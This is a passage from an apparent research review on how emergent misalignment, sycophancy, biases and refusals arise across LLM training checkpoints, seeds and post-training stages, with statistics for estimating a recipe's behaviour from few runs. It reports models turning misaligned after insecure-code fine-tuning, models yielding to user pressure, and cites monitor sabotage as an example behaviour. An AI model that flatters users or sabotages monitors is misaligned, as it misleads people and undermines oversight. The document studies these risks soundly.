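Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences to the methods' objectives. PPO penalizes movement away from the SFT model, and weakening that penalty did allow more drift. But DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of the other two methods, so the comparison can't show how much of DPO's larger effect comes from its objective. The experiment does show that preference optimization can overturn a stance set by SFT when the preference data favors a different stance strongly enough.

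### Misalignment after the task is learned

A side effect of fine-tuning may appear only after the model has learned the task. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code, using two seeds, and trained comparison models on secure code. Every model then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about how to respond to a betrayal, three times each. An automatic judge scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned.

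Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned if it scored significantly lower than its secure-code counterpart. Only two models met that standard with both seeds, and three more with one seed. For each case, the table gives the last checkpoint without a significant gap and the share of the insecure-code skill the model had learned by then.

| Model | Seed | Final gap (points) | Last safe step, out of 40 | Task learned by then (%) |
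|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 4.42 | 8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 0.99 | Gap not significant | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 100 | 1.34 | Gap not significant | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 100 | 0.34 | Gap not significant | – |
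| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 1.00 | 32 | 100.0 |

In the seven cases where misalignment appeared, the models had learned 93 percent of the task on average before they became misaligned. Researchers' conclusions therefore depend on which checkpoint they test. A researcher who tested DeepSeek-V3.1 at step 8 would have reported that the model could learn to write insecure code without broader harm, while one who tested it at step 40 would have reported severe misalignment.

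Calling these checkpoints "safe" is generous, because a small real gap can fail to reach statistical significance. Schreiber and Goldstein also picked them after seeing the test results, so a developer who stopped at the same step in a new run might do worse. Intermediate checkpoints are not available for GPT-4o, so they lowered its learning rate to 3 percent of the default instead. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98 percent of the task performance.

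Models trained on reckless medical advice showed a different order of events. All 12 became misaligned, on average after learning only 39 percent of the task, and no checkpoint had learned 90 percent of the task while still scoring normally on alignment. Bad medical advice is much closer to what the alignment test measures than insecure code is, so learning the task and failing the test may have been partly the same thing.

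### Whether a timeline belongs to the recipe or the run

Most of these timelines follow one run per recipe, and the same chance effects can influence every checkpoint in a run. The insecure-code experiments used two seeds, and the results sometimes differed between them. Qwen3-235B's last safe checkpoint came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. The three models that met the standard with only one seed are weaker evidence of a difference between seeds, since their gaps were in the same direction with both.

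The seed affected how much of the coding task a model learned before its truthfulness fell on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned the whole task by then with one seed, but just 6 percent of it with the other. Llama-3.1-70B had learned 93 percent in one run and none in the other. Whether early stopping could have protected these two models' truthfulness therefore depended on the seed.

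Pretraining timelines seem more repeatable, at least for averages. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* followed ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, including the two with loss spikes. In each run, bias rose quickly and then leveled off. The final scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet.

The project also reports that some types of bias varied much more between runs. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.4 points, compared with 3.9 for CrowS-Pairs as a whole. But that category has only 72 of the 1,677 sentence pairs. If runs differ independently from pair to pair, its spread should be larger by a factor of $\sqrt{1677/72}\approx4.8$, or about $4.8\times3.9\approx19$ points. The small number of pairs is enough to explain the larger spread, so the spread isn't evidence that this kind of bias depends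 more on the seed.

Even a temporary failure can recur in run after run. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) gave Pythia models unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the right continuation is "Mary". They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other. In the original 160-million-parameter run, accuracy started near chance, 50 percent, fell to 32 percent at step 2,000 and later rose almost to 100. Meanwhile the loss on ordinary text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, so a developer watching the loss would not have seen the dip. A measure like drift magnitude, which compares only the first and last checkpoints, would also have missed it.

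Dahiya and Blondin then tested nine more runs of the same size from the PolyPythias. Three had new seeds for everything, three changed only the data order and three changed only the initial weights. Accuracy fell below chance in all nine.

| What changed | Lowest accuracy in each run (%) |
|---|---|
| Full seed | 30.7, 14.7, 25.3 |
| Data order only | 30.7, 19.3, 36.3 |
| Initial weights only | 29.0, 35.7, 27.3 |

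The mean was 27.7 percent, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The dip therefore recurs across runs of the recipe, but its depth varies. Some of this variation may come from the timing of the checkpoints. They are 1,000 steps apart at this stage, so one run may be measured at its lowest point and another as it recovers. The failure is also more limited than the accuracy suggests. At the lowest point of the original run, the model's most probable next word was neither name in about 99 percent of the prompts, so the failure was only in how it ranked the two names.

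The repeated error appears to come from two processes that develop at different times. Early in training, some attention heads copy the repeated name and raise its probability. Later in training, another head develops that lowers it. When accuracy was lowest in the original 160-million-parameter run, this second head gave the repeated mention less than 1 percent of its attention, compared with 93 percent at the end of training. When Dahiya and Blondin put the head's final weights into the early checkpoint, accuracy rose to 69 percent.

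They did not trace the individual heads in the nine additional runs, but replacing the second "John" with a third name reduced the wrong preference in all nine. In two GPT-2 runs from Stanford CRFM, sensitivity to the repeated name again appeared before suppression. A different head eventually did the suppressing in each run.

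## What earlier checkpoints and models from the same base predict

An assistant can inherit a tendency from its base model but show it on different questions. Suppose a base model and the assistant built on it both abandon 40 percent of their answers when a user disagrees. The base model might do this mostly on questions about medicine, and the assistant mostly on questions about manners. A timeline of the average rate would look flat, but anyone who used the base model to predict which answers the assistant abandons would mostly pick the wrong ones.

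Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured how much models yield to a user and on which questions. They tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The checkpoints came from 30 open training lineages, each leading from a base model to a released one.

### Planting a verdict and applying pressure

Each test begins with a short moral account, such as one from a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The user asks whether the act was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer themselves so that every checkpoint started from the same verdict, and they ran each account twice, once with each verdict. The user then either states an opinion, questions the answer without naming an alternative ("Are you sure?") or makes a neutral remark about having looked at the question again. Finally, the model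 gives a second verdict, and the researchers record the probability of each verdict word.

The neutral remark serves as a control, because models also drop a planted verdict when nobody objects to it. At the end of Olmo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, the average probability of switching after the neutral remark was 0.46. The *amount* of yielding is the probability of switching under pressure minus the probability of switching after the neutral remark, averaged over 240 accounts. For the finished Olmo 3 7B base model, the amount was 0.54 when the pressure was an opposing opinion.

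The *item pattern* lists the effect of pressure on each account separately. Huang and Cai measure these effects in log-odds, because a model that already switches 95 percent of the time has little room to switch more often. On this scale, rises from 50 to 73 percent and from 95 to 98 percent are both roughly 1.

Two checkpoints could have similar patterns simply because both are unsure about the same accounts. To allow for this, Huang and Cai first predict the released model's pattern from an earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, which they call its unpressured *profile*. They then add that checkpoint's own item pattern (its *map*) as a predictor and see how much the error falls. They fit each prediction on four fifths of the accounts and test it on the rest:

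$$I=1-\frac{\mathrm{SSE}(\text{profile}+\text{map})}{\mathrm{SSE}(\text{profile})}$$

SSE is the sum of squared errors on the accounts left out of the fit. Suppose the released model's true effects on three such accounts are 4, 1 and 1, and the profile alone predicts 2 for each. The squared errors are 4, 1 and 1, so the SSE is 6. If adding one checkpoint's map changes the predictions to 3.5, 1.5 and 1, the SSE falls to 0.5 and $I=1-0.5/6\approx0.92$. If adding another checkpoint's map changes them to 2, 2 and 1, the SSE is 5 and $I\approx0.17$. When $I$ is 0, the map adds nothing to the profile, and when $I$ is negative, the map makes the predictions worse.

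### Yielding often precedes post-training

In most lineages, the models already yielded to an opposing opinion before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when Ai2 introduced data that included instructions. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first public checkpoint. Apertus 8B yielded little throughout pretraining, and the effect rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during SFT. The effect typically changed by 0.11 between the base and released models, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

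Other tests of sycophancy give different timelines. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. A claim placed before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", already influenced every base model. But when the user objected to a correct answer without offering an alternative, the base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained checkpoint abandoned them more often than its base did. The models had produced these answers themselves, and may be less likely to abandon them than a planted verdict.

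Yao and colleagues also explain why the share of changed answers can mislead. A model adopts the user's answer only if the claim pushes the log-odds toward it by at least as much as the model's own answer leads. If a base model's answer leads by 2 and the claim pushes by 2.5, the base model switches. If the assistant's answer leads by 4 and the claim pushes by 3, the assistant keeps its answer even though the claim moved it further.

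For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage. Huang and Cai found that post-training made the same model yield slightly less on moral accounts. The direction of the change therefore depends on the test, as it did for Yang and colleagues.

### The item pattern forms in post-training

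The results for item patterns are more consistent. In the 29 lineages that Huang and Cai could compare, the base model's map predicted little of the released model's pattern, with a median $I$ of 0.03 and no value above 0.31. In most lineages the pattern was unstable even during pretraining, since neighboring checkpoints predicted little of each other's patterns.

The table gives $I$ for the effect of an opposing opinion on six released models. A *sibling* here is a model post-trained from the same base in a different way.

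| Released model | Base | Its own SFT checkpoint | Its own DPO checkpoint | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 (Think) |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 (Instruct) |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 (Think) |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 (Instruct) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 (Meta's Instruct) |
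| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 (Hermes 3) |

Ai2 built Tülu 3 8B on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base. Tülu's DPO checkpoint removes 85 percent of the error that remains after the profile, while Meta's assistant from the same base removes 19 percent. The high DPO figure is expected, because only a final RL stage separates that checkpoint from the released model. The low figures for the base and for the other model built on it are more informative. They are low even for the two Olmo 3 versions, although Ai2 started the Instruct version's post-training from the Think version's SFT checkpoint.

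The models can differ greatly on a single account. On the peanut account, an opposing opinion raised the probability of switching from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3 8B, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's assistant. Huang and Cai picked this example for its large difference, so it isn't typical.

Siblings also have more in common than these values of $I$ suggest, because the measure removes whatever a model's unpressured answers can predict. In a more practical test that did not remove the profile, Huang and Cai tried to identify the 48 accounts on which Tülu 3 70B yields most. A list based on the model's own DPO checkpoint included about 90 percent of them, and a list based on a sibling included about 50 percent. A random list would include 20 percent, so a sibling predicts much better than chance but much less well than the model's own earlier checkpoint.

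The main exceptions are models that skipped SFT. Ai2 trained five "RL-Zero" models by RL directly from the Olmo 3 7B base, and the base's map predicted their patterns with $I$ between 0.33 and 0.94. These figures cover all the kinds of user pressure, not only opposing opinions. The models trained on mathematics and code had the highest values, perhaps because such training does little to change how a model judges moral accounts. But when Huang and Cai used the model's chat format instead of plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, the range fell to between 0.05 and 0.76, so how much a model seems to inherit depends partly on how the test presents the conversation.

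The pattern also forms at different stages in different models. RL after DPO usually changed it only slightly, but in OLMo 2 32B most of the pattern formed during RL. In SmolLM3 3B and K2-Horizon, it formed in the last stages of training.

These results are compatible with Moskvoretskii and colleagues' finding that some persona vectors form early in pretraining and still steer the finished assistant. When Huang and Cai added a direction to a model's internal activity, they changed how much the model yielded, but the items it yielded on did not become more like those of the model they were trying to match. A direction can therefore persist through training and control how strongly a trait appears without determining which questions bring it out.

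### Alike after SFT, different after DPO

Two models can also perform equally well after one stage of training and respond differently to the next. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining and trained six copies of it on another 500 million tokens each. Each copy got a different kind of text: ordinary web pages, web pages chosen by a different filter, discussions of how AI should behave, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational material. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. They then put all six copies through the same SFT and DPO, with three seeds for these stages.

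After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5 percent of harmful requests and the safety branch refused 88.2 percent. DPO, which used ordinary preference data about helpfulness, lowered the web branch's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety branch's by 24.0, leaving the safety branch about 7 points ahead. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.8 and 0.1 points, far smaller than the difference.

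The safety branch also lost less when Lu and colleagues changed the post-training or the model family.

| Training after SFT | Refusals lost, web branch (points) | Refusals lost, safety branch (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, AI-graded preferences | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO, human votes | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| RL, greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| RL, Countdown arithmetic | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| DPO, Pythia 1B instead of OLMo 2 | 25.3 | 10.5 |

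In the RL experiments, both branches learned the arithmetic equally well, so the safety branch did not keep its refusals by learning less. In the main DPO experiment, the weights of the two branches also changed by about the same amount.

The order of the text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two branches on the same filtered web text and safety text in opposite orders. The branch trained on the safety text last lost 20.9 points on average, compared with 35.9 for the branch trained on it first. Among the other four kinds of text, only the synthetic educational material gave clear protection, and only on some tests.

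The effect shrank when the extra text was a smaller fraction of all pretraining. The safety branch's advantage was 9.1 points when the copies started from the checkpoint at 49 billion tokens, 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. (The 9.1 is slightly higher than the 8.2 points above because it includes test prompts that overlap with the safety text.) So the same 500 million tokens would probably matter little at the end of a modern pretraining run.

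Keeping more refusals did not clearly make the model safer. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. Lu and colleagues also compared the branches for sycophancy, but the ranking depended on how they scored the answers.

The branches may have differed after SFT even though their refusal rates were similar. These tests used greedy decoding, so a model that only slightly favors refusing gets the same score as one that strongly favors it. The web branch could have favored refusing less strongly, in which case a small change from DPO would have been enough to remove its refusals. Sampling many answers to each request before DPO could reveal such a difference.

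### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) compares how much the base model and the instruction data influence 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment known from human psychology. In a test of anchoring, for example, the model decides what share of some resources to allocate. One version of the prompt starts with a question about whether the model would allocate more than 74 percent, and the bias score measures how much this irrelevant number changes the answer. Scores range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias.

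They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on two instruction datasets, Tulu 2 and Flan, with three seeds per combination, for a total of 12 models. If the instruction data determines the biases, models fine-tuned on the same data should have the most similar biases, and if the base model determines them, models with the same base should.

Changing the seed alone had a large effect on some biases. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu 2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, although their accuracies on the MMLU exam were almost the same (45, 46 and 45 percent). Across all 32 biases, the standard deviation among these three models averaged about 0.10. Itzhak and colleagues call the variation moderate. That is fair for the average, but a single run could give the wrong direction for some biases.

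To compare whole sets of scores, they treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured how well the points formed groups. The *silhouette score* of a point is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the other points in its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the points in the other group. The average score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 when the groups overlap.

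Grouping models by base gave a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. The base therefore mattered more than the instructions, but the groups still overlapped heavily. Models with the same base were on average only about 11 percent closer to each other than models with different bases, compared with about 4 percent for instruction data. The paper's conclusion that pretraining is the main source of the biases is reasonable as a ranking of the two influences, but saying that the base fixes an assistant's biases would overstate the result.

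Itzhak and colleagues found the same ranking in six models that other groups had fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. This is useful support because Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned their own 12 models with LoRA, which may limit how much fine-tuning can change a model.

### What each comparison held fixed

These studies can seem to disagree about how much an assistant inherits from its base because each held different parts of training fixed and so addressed a different question.

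| Study | Kept the same | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Cai, siblings | Base model | Post-training recipe and its seed, together |
| Lu and colleagues | Pretraining up to the split; the recipe for SFT and DPO | The last 500 million tokens of pretraining; seeds for the later stages |
| Itzhak and colleagues | Fine-tuning method | Base, instruction data and fine-tuning seed, in every combination |

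The two base models that Itzhak and colleagues compared, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, so it isn't surprising that swapping the base model affected their biases more than swapping the instruction data. Two runs of one pretraining recipe are much more alike, and we cannot tell from this experiment how similar their biases would be after fine-tuning.

Siblings share a base, so a tendency they both inherited from it cannot distinguish them. Huang and Cai also remove whatever can be predicted from a model's answers without pressure, which could include much of the base's influence. Their low values of $I$ are therefore compatible with the finding that biases partly depend on the base. A base can make the models trained from it broadly similar while post-training determines which questions bring out a particular weakness.

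Lu and colleagues' branches show that the measured influence of pretraining can also depend on the stage of post-training at which the models are compared. Someone who compared only the SFT checkpoints would have concluded that the data at the end of pretraining had no effect on refusals. The three seeds make it unlikely that chance in post-training produced the later difference, but all the OLMo branches came from one pretraining run. The Pythia result is some evidence that the effect isn't limited to that run.

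For the siblings, chance in post-training is harder to rule out. Huang and Cai had one run of each post-training recipe, and their error bars cover variation between test accounts, not between runs. Tülu 3 8B and Meta's assistant could therefore yield on different accounts because of their recipes, their seeds or both. Chang and colleagues found that the post-training seed barely affected which requests a model refused (a corrected correlation of 0.984). If yielding behaves like refusal, the recipes explain most of the difference. But yielding may vary more between runs, like the loosely constrained behavior that Feng and colleagues studied. Repeating the Tülu 3 recipe on the same Llama base with several new seeds would show whether seeds could explain the difference.

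## Estimating a recipe's behavior from several runs

Suppose a researcher repeats the Tülu 3 recipe with five new seeds and measures how often each model gives in to a user. The five rates will differ, and what the researcher can conclude from them depends on which property of the recipe is being estimated.

Every run that the recipe could produce has a true rate, which unlimited testing would reveal. The *mean* of these rates matters when comparing two recipes. Their *spread*, or standard deviation, determines how far a new run's rate is likely to be from the mean. A developer who worries about the worst case needs the *tail*, which is the share of runs whose rate passes some limit. No number of runs can establish the worst case itself, because the next run could always be worse. Five runs give a usable estimate of the mean, a poor estimate of the spread and very little information about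 a rare failure.

The estimate also depends on what the researcher varies between runs. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tests whether a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs, and reports 95 percent intervals over five fine-tuning seeds. The seed changes the order of the data and the initial values of the small matrices that fine-tuning adds, but all five students train on the same file of teacher outputs. The intervals therefore reflect the variation from repeated fine-tuning on that file and exclude any variation from generating a new one.

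### Four sources of error in a mean

Let $y_{rik}$ be the score of answer $k$ to item $i$ from run $r$, for example 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A standard model splits each score into five parts:

$$y_{rik}=\mu+a_r+b_i+c_{ri}+e_{rik}$$

Here $\mu$ is the recipe's mean. The run effect $a_r$ is positive if run $r$ refuses more than other runs, and the item effect $b_i$ is positive if every run tends to refuse item $i$. The interaction $c_{ri}$ reflects how run $r$ responds to item $i$ in particular, and $e_{rik}$ is the random variation from sampling one answer. In this model, the last four parts are independent, each with mean zero, and their variances are $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$, $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$, $\sigma^2_{\text{run×item}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$.

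If a researcher tests $R$ runs on the same $I$ items and draws $K$ answers to each, the average of all the scores has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{I}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run×item}}}{RI}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{RIK}.$$

A run's effect is present in all its answers, so asking that run more questions doesn't average it out. As $I$ and $K$ grow, the last three terms shrink toward zero, but the first stays at $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}/R$.

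For example, suppose the four standard deviations are 4 percentage points for runs, 30 for items, 15 for the interaction and 35 for noise. The table shows how much each source adds to the variance, in squared percentage points.

| Design | Runs | Items | Run×item | Noise | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 runs, 400 items, 10 answers each | 5.33 | 2.25 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| 3 runs, 4,000 items, 100 answers each | 5.33 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 2.4 |
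| 10 runs, 400 items, 10 answers each | 1.60 | 2.25 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 2.0 |

The second design uses 1.2 million answers, a hundred times as many as the first, but barely improves the estimate, while the third gives a better estimate with only 40,000. Treating the first design's 12,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of about 0.4 points, less than a sixth of the correct value.

The item term belongs in the formula only when the claim extends to items outside the test. When two recipes are tested on the same items, the shared difficulty of those items cancels out of the difference between the recipes. But if the recipes differ more on some items than on others, the choice of items still affects the size of that difference.

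### A current example from XLand

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured all four components in a setting where training runs take little compute. He trained small agents to find a red ball in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of simulated grid worlds where an agent sees only the squares in front of it. He trained agents with and without memory, using the same 30 seeds for each kind. He tested every trained agent on 64 new maps, then replayed it three more times on each. The maps are the items here, and the replays are the repeated answers.

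The agents with memory succeeded in 84.0 percent of episodes and those without it in 58.9 percent, and the agent with memory was ahead on 29 of the 30 seeds and tied on the other. For the agents without memory, the variances were 0.0032 for the seed, 0.0911 for the map, 0.0184 for the interaction and 0.1313 for noise. A run's score averages one attempt on each of 64 maps, so the variance among the runs' scores should be

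$$0.0032+\frac{0.0184}{64}+\frac{0.1313}{64}\approx0.0055,$$

which is a standard deviation of about 7.4 percentage points. Noise makes up 37 percent of this variance. The seed effect alone has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, so someone who ignored noise and the interaction would overstate the variation between runs by nearly a third.

These components show that a larger experiment should add seeds rather than repeated tests of each agent. Reveron-Fonseca estimates that detecting a true gap of 10 points between the two kinds of agent with 80 percent probability takes 11 seeds for each kind. A gap of 5 points would take 43, and testing every agent three times would reduce that only to 36, since most of the variation comes from the seeds.

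The recommendation changes for a yes-or-no measure, where it also helps to evaluate each run several times. Reveron-Fonseca counted a run as having "acquired" the task if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the maps at two checks in a row during training. Replaying the saved checkpoints changed this classification for 8 of the 30 agents with memory, because a run near the threshold can land on either side by luck. About 76 percent of the variance in the classification was noise, although this estimate is imprecise. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquire the task would take 93 seeds with one evaluation each, or 46 with three. A researcher who uses a cutoff to label each language model "misaligned" or "not misaligned" could have the same problem, and would benefit from sampling more answers from each model as well as training more models.

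The number of maps also limits how precisely we can estimate performance on new maps. With 64 maps, the map term alone gives the memoryless agents' mean a margin of error of $1.96\sqrt{0.0911/64}$, or about 7.4 points, regardless of the number of seeds. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take at least 140 maps.

The agents have at most about 11,000 parameters, so these variances can't be used to estimate a chatbot's. But the run×item term does vary between benchmarks for language models. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) measured the variation item by item in eight seeds of the 410-million-parameter PolyPythias, using ten checkpoints from each. It was largest on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC Challenge. The wrong options on those tests are often almost as probable as the right one, so a small difference between runs can change the answer.

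Having one model answer repeatedly can make a measurement look more reliable than it is. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) uses simulated data in which language models rate how appropriate a language learner's responses are. When the same model rated the responses five times, its ratings agreed closely (about 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the largest source of error was disagreement between models about which responses were better, and repeating one model's ratings could not reveal it.

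### Intervals from a few runs

The usual interval for the mean of $R$ independent runs is

$$\bar y\pm t_{R-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt R},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the runs' scores. The multiplier $t_{R-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution. It would be 1.96 if the researcher knew the true spread, and it is larger when $s$ comes from only a few runs. If $s$ is 4 points, the margins are:

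| Runs | Multiplier | 95% margin for the mean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | ±9.9 |
| 5 | 2.78 | ±5.0 |
| 10 | 2.26 | ±2.9 |
| 20 | 2.09 | ±1.9 |

If every run is scored on the same test, these margins include the interaction and the sampling noise, since both make the runs' scores differ. They don't include the item term, so they apply to the recipe's mean on that test. They also depend on the runs' scores roughly following a bell curve.

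The margin for the next run is much wider than the margin for the mean, because a new run has its own run effect. The margin for the next run is $t_{R-1}\,s\sqrt{1+1/R}$. With five runs and a standard deviation of 4 points, it is about ±12 points, compared with ±5 for the mean. More runs bring the margin for the next run down toward ±8 points but no further.

The spread across runs is much harder to estimate than the mean. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* retrained one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 95 percent interval for that standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Ten runs with the same standard deviation would have narrowed it to between 3.0 and 8.0. The same problem appears in the tutorial on language-model ratings, which estimates the variance in severity among its three models at 0.077,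 with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

This makes it hard to plan an experiment from a small pilot. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two recipes with 90 percent probability, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each recipe needs roughly

$$n\approx2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. The Greek project's largest effect was 6.3 points. If $\sigma$ is 4.4 points, confirming an effect of that size takes about 11 runs per recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points takes about 40. But if $\sigma$ is really 2.3 points, three runs are enough for the larger effect, and if it is 27.7 points, the number is about 400. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a guide to comparing reinforcement-learning algorithms, warns that errors in the estimated spread from a small pilot lead researchers to plan too few runs.

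Three runs can also agree by luck. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, trained simulated robots with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On average, the margin of the 95 percent interval was about 90 percent of the mean with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. On two of the tasks, however, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar scores. A researcher who stopped at three seeds on those tasks would have reported a misleadingly precise result without any sign of the problem.

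### When no run shows a behavior

Developers often want to know whether a recipe ever produces a certain behavior, such as sabotaging a monitor. If a fraction $q$ of runs would show it, the probability that $R$ independent runs all lack it is $(1-q)^R$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $q$ at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/R}$$

| Runs, none with the behavior | Upper bound on its rate among runs |
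|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |

After three clean runs, the recipe could therefore still produce the behavior in more than half of its runs. The bound also assumes that the test detects the behavior in every model that has it. If an affected model misbehaves in one answer in a thousand and the researcher draws only a hundred answers from each model, most affected runs will look clean.

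Choi and colleagues base their proposed documentation for fine-tuning recipes on bounds of this kind. The developer first sets a required score, the highest acceptable failure rate and the number of runs, then counts every run, including those it would normally discard. If five runs all reach the required score, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 37 percent at 90 percent confidence. Getting that bound below 10 percent takes 22 runs without a failure. Showing with 99 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of runs fail takes 459 runs without a failure, which is realistic for a small classifier but not for pretraining a chatbot.

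When some runs fail, the upper bound is the failure rate at which so few failures would be just improbable enough to rule that rate out. In one of Choi and colleagues' recipes, 3 of 59 runs failed, or 5 percent, but the upper bound was 11 percent, so the recipe could not pass a limit of 10 percent. With 59 runs, a recipe whose true failure rate is 5 percent would pass that limit only about 40 percent of the time.

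The bound also applies only to the exact recipe tested. When Choi and colleagues trained BERT-Base to detect invented answers to questions, none of the 59 runs failed, but when they used the same procedure on dialogue data, 20 of 29 failed.

### When runs form two clusters

A mean can mislead when runs form two clusters, as they did for Choi and colleagues' detector based on RoBERTa-Large. Its average score was 0.884, above the required 0.70, but 12 of its 59 runs fell below 0.70. More runs would make the average more precise, but the average still wouldn't show how likely the next run is to fail.

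They tested how often this matters by running 36 recipes 59 times each. Twenty-seven recipes had a mean above 0.70, but in 15 of those, more than a tenth of the runs failed. Using the median or a bootstrap interval for the mean (explained below) instead of the mean led to the same 15 bad approvals.

Requiring a recipe's mean minus two standard deviations to exceed 0.70 worked well with 59 runs but poorly with five. Sixteen recipes passed when judged on five runs, but only 11 passed when judged on all 59. A small sample often misses the cluster of low scores and so underestimates the standard deviation.

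Clusters can also make two equally good recipes appear different. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulated experiments in which two algorithms were equally good but one had twice the spread. When both algorithms' scores formed two clusters, rank-based statistical tests falsely detected a difference more than 10 percent of the time at every sample size, instead of the intended 5 percent.

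A paper is more informative if it publishes every run's score and, when the scores form clusters, estimates the share of runs in each. That estimate is very uncertain with few runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* suggests that its low score of 68.7 may reflect a failure that affects roughly one run in three, but one failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate between about 1 and 91 percent.

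### Checkpoints as repeated measurements

All the checkpoints of a run share its run effect, so a researcher who takes 20 checkpoints from each of three runs does not have 60 independent observations.

Suppose that any two of a run's $m$ checkpoints have a correlation of $\rho$ across runs. Together they are worth

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs for estimating the recipe's mean. With 20 checkpoints and a correlation of 0.9, that is about 1.1. The 60 observations are then worth little more than three, while a formula that treats them as independent would make the standard error more than four times too small.

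Averaging a few neighboring checkpoints, as Heineman and colleagues did, is still useful because it gives each run one smoothed score.

When a study needs every checkpoint, for instance to fit a curve over training, it can give each run a *random intercept*. The statistical model then includes a shift that moves each run's whole curve up or down, with the shifts drawn from a normal distribution. The study can instead calculate clustered standard errors, which allow for any correlation among checkpoints from the same run.

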